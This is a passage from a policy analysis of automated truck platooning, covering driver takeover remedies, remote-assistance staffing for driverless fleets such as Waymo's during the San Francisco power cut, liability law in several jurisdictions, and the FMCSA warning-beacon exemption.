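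It also tested single cars whose drivers could see the road and could not brake. In a platoon, the most urgent threat is usually the truck ahead braking, and sharing the steering wheel does not help with that. The drivers in Hjälmdahl and colleagues' study steered badly when ten metres behind a trailer, which is another reason to doubt that the benefit would carry over to following trucks.

The Tesla users interviewed by Suryana and colleagues could describe habits that had formed over a long time on real roads and would never appear in a 90-minute simulator session. But interviews cannot measure reaction times, and a driver who says they felt in control may have reacted slowly. The simulator can measure reaction times, but it is less realistic. An obvious next step is to test experienced users of automated vehicles in a simulator and compare what they say about their control with how quickly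 they react.

### Which remedies help

A remedy can give drivers more time to take over or reduce the time they need. Several popular proposals do neither in an emergency stop, though they may still help in slower events.

A screen on the back of the trailer can show following drivers the road ahead of the lead truck. In Zhang's urgent test, the 12 of 22 drivers who followed a truck with such a screen looked ahead 73% of the time, compared with 62% for those behind a normal trailer. Calvert and colleagues say that the screen can also lead to less severe responses in critical situations, but they consider it an open question whether it makes an appropriate response more likely. The screen should help most with hazards that develop over several seconds, such as a queue or a closed lane. In a longer platoon, every screen would have to show the view from the first truck, since a camera on the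 second would mostly show the back of the first.

The effect of training is harder to judge. Calvert and colleagues want drivers to practise regaining awareness of the road quickly, and to learn how the system works and when not to intervene. This should reduce mode confusion but may improve reaction times less, because the drivers in Zhang's study had already practised and expected the request. Training also wears off if drivers rarely use it, so a company would need to test its drivers regularly instead of relying on a certificate.

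A longer gap is the most direct way to give a following driver more time to brake, but it gives up much of the reason for platooning. A driver who needs three seconds to take over would need a gap of about 67 metres at 80 km/h, whereas Zhang cites 0.2 to 0.3 seconds as the headway range that effectively saves fuel. A better compromise is for the software to keep the gap short while it drives and widen it before a planned handover. The driver would then take over at a safe distance instead of spending the next minute and a half creating one.

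Handover signals can be an inexpensive way to help drivers take over. A button that transfers control at a definite moment is clearer than a steering wheel that transfers it depending on how hard someone pushes, provided the display also shows who is driving. Zhang recommends warnings in several steps for people who may be asleep, so that they wake up before they have to act. Requiring drivers to use mounted devices would also save nearly three seconds, which is more than most changes to the warning are likely to save. A display that needs constant attention takes the driver's eyes off the road, so adding information does not always help.

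The remaining remedy is to stop relying on the driver and have the truck reach a safe state by itself. The ENSEMBLE project's two kinds of platooning differ in whether they do this. "Supported" platoons rely on the driver as long as the situation is safe and the driver can react in time, which in effect assumes that the takeover check will succeed. In an intermediate type, which the project later dropped, the system would have coped for "x seconds" and, if necessary, stopped the truck in its own lane or the rightmost one. The takeover check is a way to work out *x*. In "autonomous" platoons, the truck has to reach a safe stopping area, such as a fuel station, without help.

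In emergencies at short headways, only this last approach does not require a person to react faster than people can. It does not always require stopping. If lane markings vanish for 50 metres, slowing slightly and holding course is safer than braking hard or handing control to a startled driver. Road authorities can help by repainting markings promptly after roadworks.

A truck can bring itself to a safe state only if its software detects that something is wrong. Tests of drivers cannot show how often the software will fail to do this, so the developer has to test the software too, for example by disabling or misaligning sensors on a test track and recording how often it detects the fault.

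## Staffing remote oversight of driverless vehicles

When a driverless truck stops on the shoulder, someone has to decide what it does next. The company relies on staff in an office, sometimes on another continent, who each serve many vehicles. How much they can oversee depends on what they are allowed to do and how many are on duty when vehicles need help.

### Advising, driving and monitoring from a distance

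People use "remote operator" for several different jobs. The last row of the table applies each job to a driverless follower in a platoon.

| | Remote assistance | Remote driving | Fleet monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the exchange | The vehicle, by sending a request | Usually the remote driver, once the vehicle is stuck | Staff, when they notice a problem |
| Who may refuse | The software can reject the advice | The software can withhold control or cap the speed | The software can wait for a safe moment, but the company decides |
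| Who controls movement | The software | The remote driver | The software |
| Use in a platoon | Advising a follower how to pass an unusual lane closure | Moving a stranded follower out of the traffic lane | Splitting up convoys before a snowstorm |

Aurora's trucks in Texas are the closest thing on public roads to driverless followers, although they don't follow a leader. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies about their remote staff. Aurora (2026) replied that its specialists can only advise, and that a truck acts on their suggestions only if it can find a safe way to do so. If nobody answers a request, the truck should still make itself safe, for example by pulling off the freeway.

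Tesla gives its staff more control. Tesla told Markey that they may drive a robotaxi remotely as a last resort, but they can take over only at 2 mph or less, and the software limits them to 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has never used remote driving. It has a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph. Waymo said in its reply that nobody had used the tool outside training as of February 2026.

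Staff who give remote advice can also have authority over what a vehicle does. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, lets its remote agents approve manoeuvres outside a vehicle's pre-approved driving behaviour. The software still does the steering, but the agent has made a decision, because the vehicle would not have made the manoeuvre without approval.

None of these arrangements helps in an emergency stop. If video takes 250 milliseconds to reach a remote driver and the brake command takes as long to return, the total delay is half a second. With a 0.6-second headway, that leaves the driver a tenth of a second to react.

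Remote assistance is also limited because it starts only when the vehicle requests it. In March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) presents the incident as exposing the limits of remote supervision when the public needs urgent intervention. If a car does not detect that it is in the way, nothing prompts it to request help, so someone else has to notice and contact the company.

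### Waymo's 70 agents and the Senate dispute

Waymo has published more about its remote staff than most of its competitors have. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistance agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 vehicles. About half work in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half work in two cities in the Philippines.

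When a car sends a request, the system assigns the request to an available agent with the right certification. Agents return to the pool after answering and do not watch particular cars. Requests range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. A senior team, based entirely in the United States, deals with collisions and the police.

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) objects to the use of remote agents who work overseas or lack American driving licences, and to the lack of any common limit on delay. It also criticises all seven companies for refusing to disclose how often remote staff intervene.

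The objection about delay is the weakest. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. A 2019 conference paper by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues, which Markey's staff cite, suggests that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. But Waymo's agents don't drive, and their exchanges with a car take seconds. In a ten-second exchange, having the agent in the Philippines rather than the United States adds 0.2 seconds of round-trip delay, or 2%. Markey's staff concede that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance.

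The worst delays can also be much longer than the average. May Mobility's delay is usually 100 to 140 milliseconds, but its worst is 500. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, reported a worst case of 333 milliseconds, and Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

The objection about licences is stronger. A Philippine driving test is unlikely to cover American rules on school buses, and agents need to know the rules to give good advice. Waymo replies that it trains overseas agents in local road rules, requires good English and retrains everyone every six months. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme against an industry standard and confirmed that it complied. The audit is useful evidence about training and procedures, but outsiders cannot learn from it how often the agents are wrong.

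The objection about secrecy is the strongest. Waymo considers the number of requests immaterial because the software resolves the vast majority before an agent answers. That is a reason to also publish the number of requests that agents answer, not to withhold both figures. Motional, another developer, told Markey that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. These percentages show that the kind of help its cars need has changed, but not whether the total number of interactions has risen or fallen.

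Senator Markey has since asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, to investigate. His office also announced that he was preparing legislation (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

### How many agents are enough

The average number of busy agents is

vehicles × requests per vehicle per hour × seconds per request ÷ 3,600

Waymo keeps its request rate secret, so this example relies on assumptions. If all 3,000 vehicles are on the road, each sends one request an hour that an agent has to answer, and each answer takes 45 seconds, then an average of 37.5 of the 70 agents are busy (3,000 × 1 × 45 ÷ 3,600).

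Seventy agents can answer 5,600 such requests an hour. With 3,000 vehicles, they fall behind once the average passes about 1.9 requests per vehicle per hour (5,600 ÷ 3,000). The table shows how this limit changes with fleet size and the time each request takes.

| Fleet | Limit at 45 seconds per request | Limit at 90 seconds per request |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 vehicles | 1.87 per vehicle per hour | 0.93 |
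| 4,000 vehicles | 1.40 | 0.70 |

*Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports a June 2026 recall of nearly 4,000 Waymo robotaxis, so a fleet of 4,000 is realistic. Waymo expects its request rate per mile to keep falling as the software improves, so the number of agents may not need to grow in proportion to the fleet. If the fleet grew from 3,000 to 4,000 vehicles, the rate would have to fall by a quarter to keep the workload of 70 agents the same.

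The true limits could be higher than these because some vehicles are parked or charging at any given time. They could also be lower, because the 70 agents include the senior team and others may lack the certification for a particular request.

With 37.5 agents busy on average, 70 agents is a generous number if the cars need help at unrelated times. The number needed at any moment then varies with a standard deviation of about √37.5, or 6.1. All 70 would be busy only if demand rose more than five standard deviations above its average, which would almost never happen by chance.

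The assumption that requests are unrelated does not hold during a power cut, because hundreds of cars meet dark traffic signals in the same hour. Suppose all 70 agents are free when a burst of requests arrives. They answer the first 70 in 45 seconds and the next 70 by 90 seconds. The 141st car gets its answer after 135 seconds and, if it stopped to wait, has been stationary for all of that time. The same 141 requests spread over an hour would have kept fewer than two agents busy on average.

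### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote agent for confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes "a concentrated spike in these requests", which created a backlog and delayed some responses. Waymo had introduced the confirmation rule as a precaution during early deployment and was changing it to suit the size of its fleet.

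At a hearing in January 2026, Waymo refused to say how many of its cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, in a filing to the state's public utilities commission, Waymo (2026) disclosed that 829 of its vehicles had driven in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m., and that they had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some news reports mistook the number of stops for the number of vehicles.

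The city gave its own account in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The table combines the two.

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Some traffic signals are already dark | Waymo |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic | SFMTA |
| About 3 p.m. | Emergency dispatchers start calling Waymo's hotline | SFMTA |
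| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise well above their usual volume | Waymo |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car, which delays its arrival by 40 minutes | SFMTA |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service | Waymo |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports about automated vehicles than at any other time that day | SFMTA |

The backlog of requests cannot explain everything, since the car at the substation was in the way more than two hours before the surge Waymo describes. Waymo points out that some of the 1,593 long stops may also have had ordinary causes, such as congestion. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so even if every long stop happened at one, more than three-quarters of the crossings involved no long stop.

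This comparison of the staffing example with these figures assumes that Waymo had the same fleet and number of agents as in February, that all 829 cars were in the area at once, and that the other 2,171 vehicles each sent one request an hour. Those requests would occupy 27 agents and leave 43 for the power cut. Forty-three agents can answer about 57 requests a minute, so each of the 829 cars would get an answer about every 14.5 minutes. A car that needed confirmation after every five minutes of driving would then be stationary for about nine and a half minutes each time.

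Over the 55 minutes between the surge and the suspension, this would produce more than 3,000 long stops. Waymo recorded about half that number in 11 hours. The real surge was therefore milder than the example, either because fewer cars were in the area at once or because they needed confirmation less often. It still delayed an ambulance and at least one fire engine. An agent-to-vehicle ratio that is adequate for most of a surge can still leave a few cars stopped where they block emergency vehicles.

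The overload affected the cars' requests for help and the public's reports about the cars at the same time. Dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes. One caller was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. State law now requires companies to connect such callers to a person within 30 seconds.

Waymo's cars resolved over 96% of the long stops by driving on, and staff had to collect the rest. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city documented at least four incidents in which first responders had moved automated vehicles. City records probably miss others, because crews in an emergency have more urgent work than reporting them.

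Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that Waymo's San Francisco outage looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. In a Reuters analysis reprinted by Insurance Journal as *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), he said he wanted regulators to demand proof that Waymo could handle an earthquake.

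Koopman's diagnosis fits the evidence on the queue. The cars followed their confirmation rule, and nobody has shown that an agent gave a wrong answer. The failure was keeping a rule from when the fleet was small without enough people to apply it in a crisis. It makes more sense to question whoever was responsible for reviewing that rule and the staffing plan than any of the agents on duty.

Waymo has mostly tried to reduce the number of requests from its cars. It can now mark an area as having lost power, so that cars there need less confirmation, and an alert warns staff when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase. This is cheaper than employing hundreds of people for a rare event, and it should work for power cuts. A flood or an earthquake would raise different questions, and the software may have no setting for such events.

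City supervisors wanted commitments on staffing at a hearing in March 2026. Waymo's incident response manager, Sam Cooper, accepted "full responsibility for the communication gaps" but could not say how many extra staff the company had hired, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Another manager, Chinmay Jain, said that the agents' location made no difference that day and that Waymo could increase the number on duty as demand rose. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that company representatives also declined to say how long the cars had blocked traffic. Without that figure, outsiders can't judge how badly the queue performed.

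The disputes continued after the hearing. KQED reports that one supervisor, Bilal Mahmood, has also submitted a letter of inquiry about a traffic breakdown on 4 July.

### Who answers for bad advice

Remote agents' answers came late in San Francisco, and they can also be wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. Markey's staff cite this incident as evidence against the companies' shared assurance that their software would ignore dangerous advice.

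The companies' assurance is more plausible for some mistakes than for others, because a car's ability to reject advice protects much better against collisions than against misreading a situation. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. The car could check that advice against its own sensors. But a car also requests help when its software cannot interpret a scene, and it may then have no independent way to check the answer. If an agent wrongly tells it that a bus's stop sign is not in use, the manoeuvre can be illegal even though the road ahead is clear.

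All the companies insist that their software remains in charge. Motional told Markey that its automated driving system "retains full responsibility" for judging road conditions and carrying out manoeuvres safely. The companies say this to reassure people about safety, but it also makes it harder for them to blame their agents. If the software makes every driving decision, the company that built and approved it should answer for the software's decision to act on an agent's bad advice.

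The agent may still share the blame. An agent who had a clear picture, knew the rule and answered carelessly has done something wrong, even from 13,000 kilometres away. The agent is less to blame if the video was poor, the question was ambiguous or the training had not covered school buses. Markey's staff ask whether the agent held an American licence and whether delay had made the information out of date. Both questions are largely about choices the company made.

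Working conditions are another such choice. The table shows what five companies told Markey.

| Company | Hours | What happens after a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12-hour shifts, three or four days a week | An investigation of how the error occurred, which may change the tools or procedures |
| May Mobility | Shifts of 7 hours 45 minutes, with a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked | A simulation of the event and individual counselling, then dismissal if severe problems persist |
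| Tesla | Typically 7.5 hours of active work | Temporary removal from duty for coaching if an audit finds a gap in knowledge |
| Waymo | Typically 9-hour shifts | Immediate loss of certification until the agent completes retraining |
| Zoox | Regular breaks, but no shift length given | Feedback from supervisors, who monitor performance as it happens |

Aurora's 12-hour shifts stand out, but a specialist who occasionally advises a stopped truck has a different job from someone who answers requests all day. Shift length is a poor measure of workload without the number of requests per agent, which the companies do not disclose.

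Waymo also measures how accurately and how quickly its agents handle requests. These two goals can conflict when a queue is growing. An agent who rushes an answer to clear the backlog risks losing certification, while the manager who set the staffing level may face no comparable penalty. This could make the agent a moral crumple zone. Aurora's approach, as the company describes it, is better suited to tracing responsibility because Aurora asks why the error happened and considers changing the system.

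Contractors make responsibility harder to trace. Waymo oversees its agents in the Philippines through vendor partners as well as its own supervisors, so the company that employs an agent may not be the one that makes the software. After an error, the contractor might blame the way the question appeared on the agent's screen, while Waymo might blame the contractor's supervision. Waymo is the natural company to hold to account first because it chose the contractor, designed the question and set the conditions under which a car accepts the answer. Waymo could then pursue the contractor itself.

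Even if the agents were replaced, the software's maker would still need to be questioned. In November 2026, NHTSA was examining whether Waymo's 2025 software recall had stopped its cars from driving past school buses' stop signs (Chen, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, 2026).

### Remote staff for convoys

Platoons would make surges in requests more common, because trucks in a convoy meet the same problem within seconds of each other. Suppose a company runs 100 convoys, each with four driverless followers. If each follower makes one request per hour and each request takes 45 seconds, the 400 followers keep five agents busy on average, so the company employs ten to leave a margin. An ice storm then makes every follower request help at once. Each agent has 40 requests to handle, and the last trucks wait half an hour for their answers.

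A robotaxi at a dark junction can wait where it is, although it holds up the traffic behind it. A follower on a motorway has to leave the traffic lane before it can wait, and four long trucks need a long stretch of shoulder. The company could limit the number of convoys on the road to what its staff can handle in bad weather. Zoox already monitors how busy its remote staff are and reduces the number of available robotaxis if necessary.

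Sending one request per convoy would also help. The ten agents would then have 100 requests to answer and would finish in seven and a half minutes. The lead driver, having just driven over the same ice, could often answer even sooner than the remote centre, but would be advising four trucks while driving a fifth. The company would have to show that one person can do both before holding that person responsible for the advice.

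## Naming the responsible party in law before deployment

A haulage company can decide which of its staff to discipline after a mistake, but only the law can determine whom an injured member of the public may sue and whom the state may prosecute. If lawmakers have not decided this before a crash, the driver, the haulage company and the software developer can each blame the others.

A hypothetical crash makes legal systems easier to compare. A person drives the first truck of a platoon, two driverless trucks follow, and a haulage company runs all three. On a motorway, the second truck fails to make room for a merging car and injures the car's driver.

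### Five options for a lawmaker

Lawmakers have roughly five options, and most countries combine several of them.

| Option | Deterrence | Compensation | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the occupant as the driver | Encourages attention but puts little pressure on the developer | Uncertain if the victim has to prove fault | Fair in slow events, unfair when nobody could react in time |
| Name a human supervisor | Encourages careful answers to the vehicle's requests | Poor, since few employees could pay for a serious injury | Fair only if the supervisor had the time and information to act |
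| License an operating company | Strong, because a regulator can withdraw the licence before anyone gets hurt | None, unless the licence requires insurance | Fair, since the company chooses the routes and staffing |
| Hold the manufacturer answerable | Reaches the people who set the headway and braking rules | Slow if the victim has to prove a defect | Fair for defects, less so for poor maintenance |
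| Pay victims without proof of fault | Indirect, through insurance premiums | Fast and reliable | Blames nobody, but may leave the cause unexamined |

No option does well on every criterion. If a law only provides compensation for victims, a dangerous braking rule can remain in use. A law that only requires companies to be licensed does not cover an injured motorist's hospital bill.

### Germany's drivers, supervisors and keepers

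German law first holds the keeper liable, the person or company that runs a vehicle on its own account. The keeper must pay for harm caused by the vehicle's operation even if nobody made a mistake. Force majeure is an exception, but faults in a vehicle's automation do not normally qualify, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages). Victims can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. The keeper's liability is capped, at €10 million for deaths and injuries when an automated driving function causes the harm.

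A driver is also liable, but only if at fault. The law presumes fault, so drivers have to prove that they took proper care. How this applies to a person overseeing an automated vehicle depends on which of three roles they have.

Under section 1a(4) of Germany's Road Traffic Act, as reproduced by the legal publisher Haufe, anyone who switches on a level 3 system and uses it to control the vehicle remains its driver, even with their hands off the wheel. The driver may look away from the road but must take over without delay when the system prompts them to, or when they ought to notice that it can no longer be used as intended. Few people have tested this arrangement, because Mercedes-Benz and BMW announced in early 2026 that they would drop their level 3 systems, citing high costs and low demand.

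Since 2021, German law has allowed level 4 vehicles with no driver in areas that the authorities approve. Each vehicle needs a technical supervisor, a named person who can deactivate it and approve manoeuvres but does not have to watch it constantly. The vehicle must check every manoeuvre it receives, refuse any that would endanger people, and bring itself to a safe stop if it loses its radio link. The law does not presume that the supervisor is at fault, so the victim has to prove a careless breach of duty.

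Under the German transport ministry's ordinance on remote driving, someone who steers a vehicle from a distance is legally the driver for as long as they are steering or ought to be (Bundesministerium für Verkehr, *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge*, 2025). The ordinance is in force from 1 December 2025 to 30 November 2030. The law firm CMS explains in *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren* that the company operating the system counts as the vehicle's keeper and is liable without fault.

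The difference in the burden of proof is sensible because a remote driver controls the vehicle's movement and so has to explain a crash, while a supervisor who only approves manoeuvres usually knows less about what went wrong.

Under the ordinance, remote drivers must be at least 21, have held the right class of licence for three years, work for the keeper and be located in Germany. They may control only one vehicle at a time. The keeper must train them and have insurance that covers their liability. The freight association DSLV objected to the training rule in 2024, arguing that hauliers do not run driving schools, but the ministry kept it.

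If the combined delay of the video and steering signals exceeds 0.2 seconds, the vehicle must slow down enough that it travels no further during the delay than it would have in 0.2 seconds at its original speed. With a delay of 0.25 seconds, a truck travelling at 80 km/h must slow to 64 km/h.

These rules make it hard for the lead driver to control the second truck legally. If a court decided that the lead driver was steering it remotely, the platoon would break the rule against driving two vehicles at once. The second truck therefore needs its own level 4 approval, which requires it to drive itself within its approved area. A truck that can only copy the one in front would probably not qualify.

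The lead driver could perhaps act as the technical supervisor, since the definition does not exclude this. But the driver would also have to meet the requirements in a separate ordinance on autonomous vehicles, which Verkehrslexikon reproduces, and supervise two trucks while driving a third.

After the crash, the motorist would claim from the haulier's insurer without having to identify who was at fault. This arrangement is easier to justify for a haulage company than for a family that keeps a car. In the bill for the 2021 law, published by the Deutscher Bundestag, the government assumed that private citizens would not be keepers of such vehicles in the foreseeable future.

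European approval rules also limit what a person in the second truck could do. According to the parliamentary research service, a fully automated vehicle with a manual mode may switch modes only when stationary. A driver in such a truck could not take over at 80 km/h, so nobody could fairly blame them for failing to. As of May 2026, EU approval for level 4 vehicles was limited to small series of up to 1,500 a year.

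### Britain's authorised companies and licensed operators

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts most of the responsibility for driving on companies, but much of the Act depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the government planned to implement it fully in the second half of 2027, with pilots of driverless passenger services from spring 2026.

The Act distinguishes between three parties:

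- The authorised self-driving entity, typically the manufacturer or software developer, answers for how the vehicle drives itself. It can face fines, restrictions on the vehicle and, if it hides or falsifies safety information, prosecution.
- A user-in-charge sits where they could take control but is not driving. They are immune from prosecution for offences arising from how the vehicle drives, such as speeding, but lose this immunity if they fail to take over by the end of the warning period after a request. They remain responsible for matters such as insurance and the load.
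- A licensed operator oversees journeys that have no user-in-charge and has to deal with problems such as breakdowns.

The user-in-charge rule is close to a statutory version of the takeover check. It protects the person while the software drives and holds them responsible only after the law has given them time to respond. Its fairness will depend on how long the warning period is and whether the warning reaches them.

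In the example, the second truck would need a licensed operator and an authorised company responsible for its software. Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the truck's insurer would pay the motorist if the truck had caused the crash while driving itself. The insurer could then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

Under the 2024 Act, a vehicle travels autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. If the haulier tells the lead driver to watch the followers and brake them in an emergency, the followers may not count as self-driving, and the legal protections that depend on that status could no longer apply. A British haulier would have to decide whether a person controls the followers or a company answers for them.

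### California, Texas and the driver as a company

California's Vehicle Code defines the operator of an autonomous vehicle as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, the person who causes the technology to engage. A lead driver who presses a button to start the platoon might therefore be the legal operator of the second truck. That would be odd, since pressing the button gives the driver no control over how the second truck responds to a merging car.

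The state relies more on permits. A manufacturer needs permission from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and must show it can cover $5 million in damages. According to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), rules adopted on 28 April 2026 let the DMV restrict part of a driverless fleet's operations and let police cite companies for their cars' traffic violations. The DMV's 2025 proposal for these rules would also have opened its permits to heavy trucks, which the state had long excluded. The example platoon could run only if its operator had a permit covering trucks of that size.

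The Texas definition is simpler. Since 2017, the state's traffic law has treated the owner of an automated driving system as the vehicle's operator, whether or not anyone is on board. A 2025 law also requires companies to get state authorisation before running driverless commercial vehicles. The second truck's legal operator would be the owner of its automated driving system, which might not be the haulier.

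Neither state has a German-style rule making the keeper pay regardless of fault. The injured motorist would normally have to show that someone was negligent or that the product was defective. In practice, insurers may settle quickly, but the motorist is less certain whom to sue.

### The manufacturer's share

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defects, even without proof of carelessness. They can also be liable for defects that arise after the sale if they still control the product, for example through updates.

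This suits platoons, because courts must consider how a product and the products connected to it can be expected to affect each other. A developer could not defend a braking rule by arguing that it worked well when the truck drove alone. The court can presume a defect if one is likely and the case is so complex that the victim would have excessive difficulty proving it.

The directive does not apply to trucks already on the market, which fall under the older rules. An injured motorist could claim under the directive, but the haulier could not claim for its own wrecked truck, because the directive excludes property used only for professional purposes.

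The UN's vehicle rules deal with permission to drive, not compensation. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires a moving vehicle to have a driver. Since 2022, an amendment has treated an automated driving system as meeting this requirement if it complies with technical rules and the law of the country where it operates.

A draft UN regulation on automated driving systems, scheduled for a vote in June 2026, focuses on the manufacturer, which must have a documented safety case and a safety management system and must continue to monitor its vehicles on the road. Approval under such a regulation would help an investigator find the company that vouched for the second truck's software, but it would not oblige that company to pay the motorist.

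### Laws written for platoons

Several American states have changed their traffic laws for platoons, mainly because a headway of 0.6 seconds would normally count as following too closely. These laws make short gaps legal but contain little about who is responsible for them.

Georgia's 2017 law exempts the operator of any non-leading vehicle in a "coordinated platoon" from the state's following-distance rule. A Texas law passed the same year allows an operator to rely on a connected braking system to keep a safe distance. Both are written as if each following vehicle has an operator, so another part of the law has to identify the operator of a driverless one.

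In 2018, Kentucky instead required a qualified driver with a commercial licence behind the wheel of every truck in a platoon, so the example platoon would be illegal there. The rule makes it easy to name someone responsible for each truck, but it does not give that person enough time to brake.

Chinese pilot permissions, such as Pony.ai's for convoys that need nobody at the wheel of the following trucks, come closer to the example, but they cover testing, not who pays for a crash. Shenzhen's 2022 regulation on intelligent vehicles, which applies only in that city, makes the driver liable if an automated vehicle has one, and the owner or manager liable if it doesn't. Whoever pays can then seek repayment from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash.

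The table applies these rules to the second truck, assuming that the haulier has obtained all the permissions it needs.

| Legal system | Who is the driver? | Who needs permission? | Who pays the motorist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Nobody; a technical supervisor oversees the truck | The manufacturer and keeper, for the truck and its operating area | The keeper's insurer, without proof of fault |
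| Britain, once the Act is fully in force | Nobody, provided the truck counts as self-driving | The authorised company and the licensed operator | The truck's insurer, which may recover the money from others |
| California | Arguably whoever engaged the system | The manufacturer | Whoever was negligent or made a defective product, or their insurer |
| Texas | The owner of the automated driving system, for traffic law | The company running the truck | As in California |
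| Shenzhen | Nobody | The company running the truck | The owner or manager, if the truck was at fault |

In most of these systems, the lead driver is not the second truck's driver. The lead driver can still be liable for their own mistakes, such as cutting across the merging car when the second truck then follows. But having a person in the lead truck does not determine who pays for driving errors in the trucks behind.

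### From the driver's triangles to the company's beacons

A US federal rule requires the driver of a truck stopped on the road or shoulder to place warning devices, usually three reflective triangles, around it within ten minutes, but a driverless truck has nobody aboard to do this.

In December 2024, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) refused a request from Waymo and Aurora to use lights on the cab instead (FMCSA, *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation*, 2024). Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* (2026) reports that the agency thought the proposal lacked the monitoring needed to ensure safety. Aurora sued, then dropped the case in 2025 after receiving a temporary waiver.

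The agency changed its answer on 7 October 2026, when it granted a five-year exemption to Aurora and other companies with level 4 trucks. According to *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* (2026), the conditions include switching on flashing amber beacons within five minutes of a stop, reporting relevant crashes within five days and submitting annual reports.

FMCSA concluded that beacons would probably be at least as safe as triangles. Infobae's *Estados Unidos autorizó a los camiones sin conductor a prescindir de los* (2026) reports that, in studies the agency reviewed, motorists began braking or changing lanes further from a truck with beacons than from one with triangles, and at night they passed the truck with beacons more slowly. When a truck has someone on board, using beacons also means that person doesn't have to walk along the motorway shoulder.

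Aurora's record on the road is weaker evidence. According to FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026), 34 trucks drove more than 500,000 miles under the waiver between October 2025 and January 2026 without a crash while stopped with the beacons on. But the mileage has little to do with how well the beacons work, and they were on for only about ten hours in total. Even if a stopped truck had a crash every 3.3 hours on average, there would be about a one-in-20 chance of seeing none in ten hours.

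The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents small-business truckers, opposed the exemption. Land Line's *OOIDA pokes holes in driverless truck exemption request* (2026) quotes the group's objection that the studies did not cover enough kinds of road, weather and traffic. Its best argument concerns trucks just beyond a bend or hill. If a truck stops within 500 feet (152 metres) of an obstruction to view, its driver must put a warning device 100 to 500 feet from the truck, towards the obstruction. At 65 mph, an approaching motorist covers 500 feet in just over five seconds. A beacon on the cab cannot warn that motorist if the hill hides the cab.

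OOIDA also asked what happens if the truck tips over or the lights fail. FMCSA replied that triangles can fall over too, that drivers can misplace them or be too badly hurt to place them, and that it had no data showing beacons fail more often. This is a fair reply about tipped trucks, but it does not answer the point about hills, which may hide a working beacon.

OOIDA has an obvious commercial interest in keeping drivers in trucks, and its president, Todd Spencer, mentioned truckers' livelihoods alongside safety. That interest is a reason to check its arguments rather than ignore them, since whether the argument about hills is sound doesn't depend on who makes it.

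In Land Line's *Driverless truck fleets could expand with FMCSA exemption* (2026), a commenter, Chris Hughes, raised another objection, asking whether the carrier, the truck manufacturer or the software company would be accountable after a crash. The exemption makes the carrier responsible for using the beacons and reporting crashes, but it does not specify who would pay if a software fault caused a beacon to fail.

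The exemption also faces a court challenge. Kostas Giannoulias, who hauls freight in a cargo van, challenged the earlier waivers. On 5 October an appeals court refused to suspend the waiver while the case continued. That same day he asked the court to reconsider, saying that an Aurora employee had supplied new evidence.

If the example platoon had stopped on an American shoulder, the duties would have differed from truck to truck. The lead driver would still have had to place triangles around the first truck, assuming it was conventional. The followers could have used beacons if they qualified as level 4. Aurora expects to have 30,000 driverless trucks by 2030, according to Land Line's *Expect to see more driverless trucks in 2027* (2026). The annual reports should therefore eventually provide far better evidence than ten hours of flashing-light use.

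### California takes Waymo off the freeway

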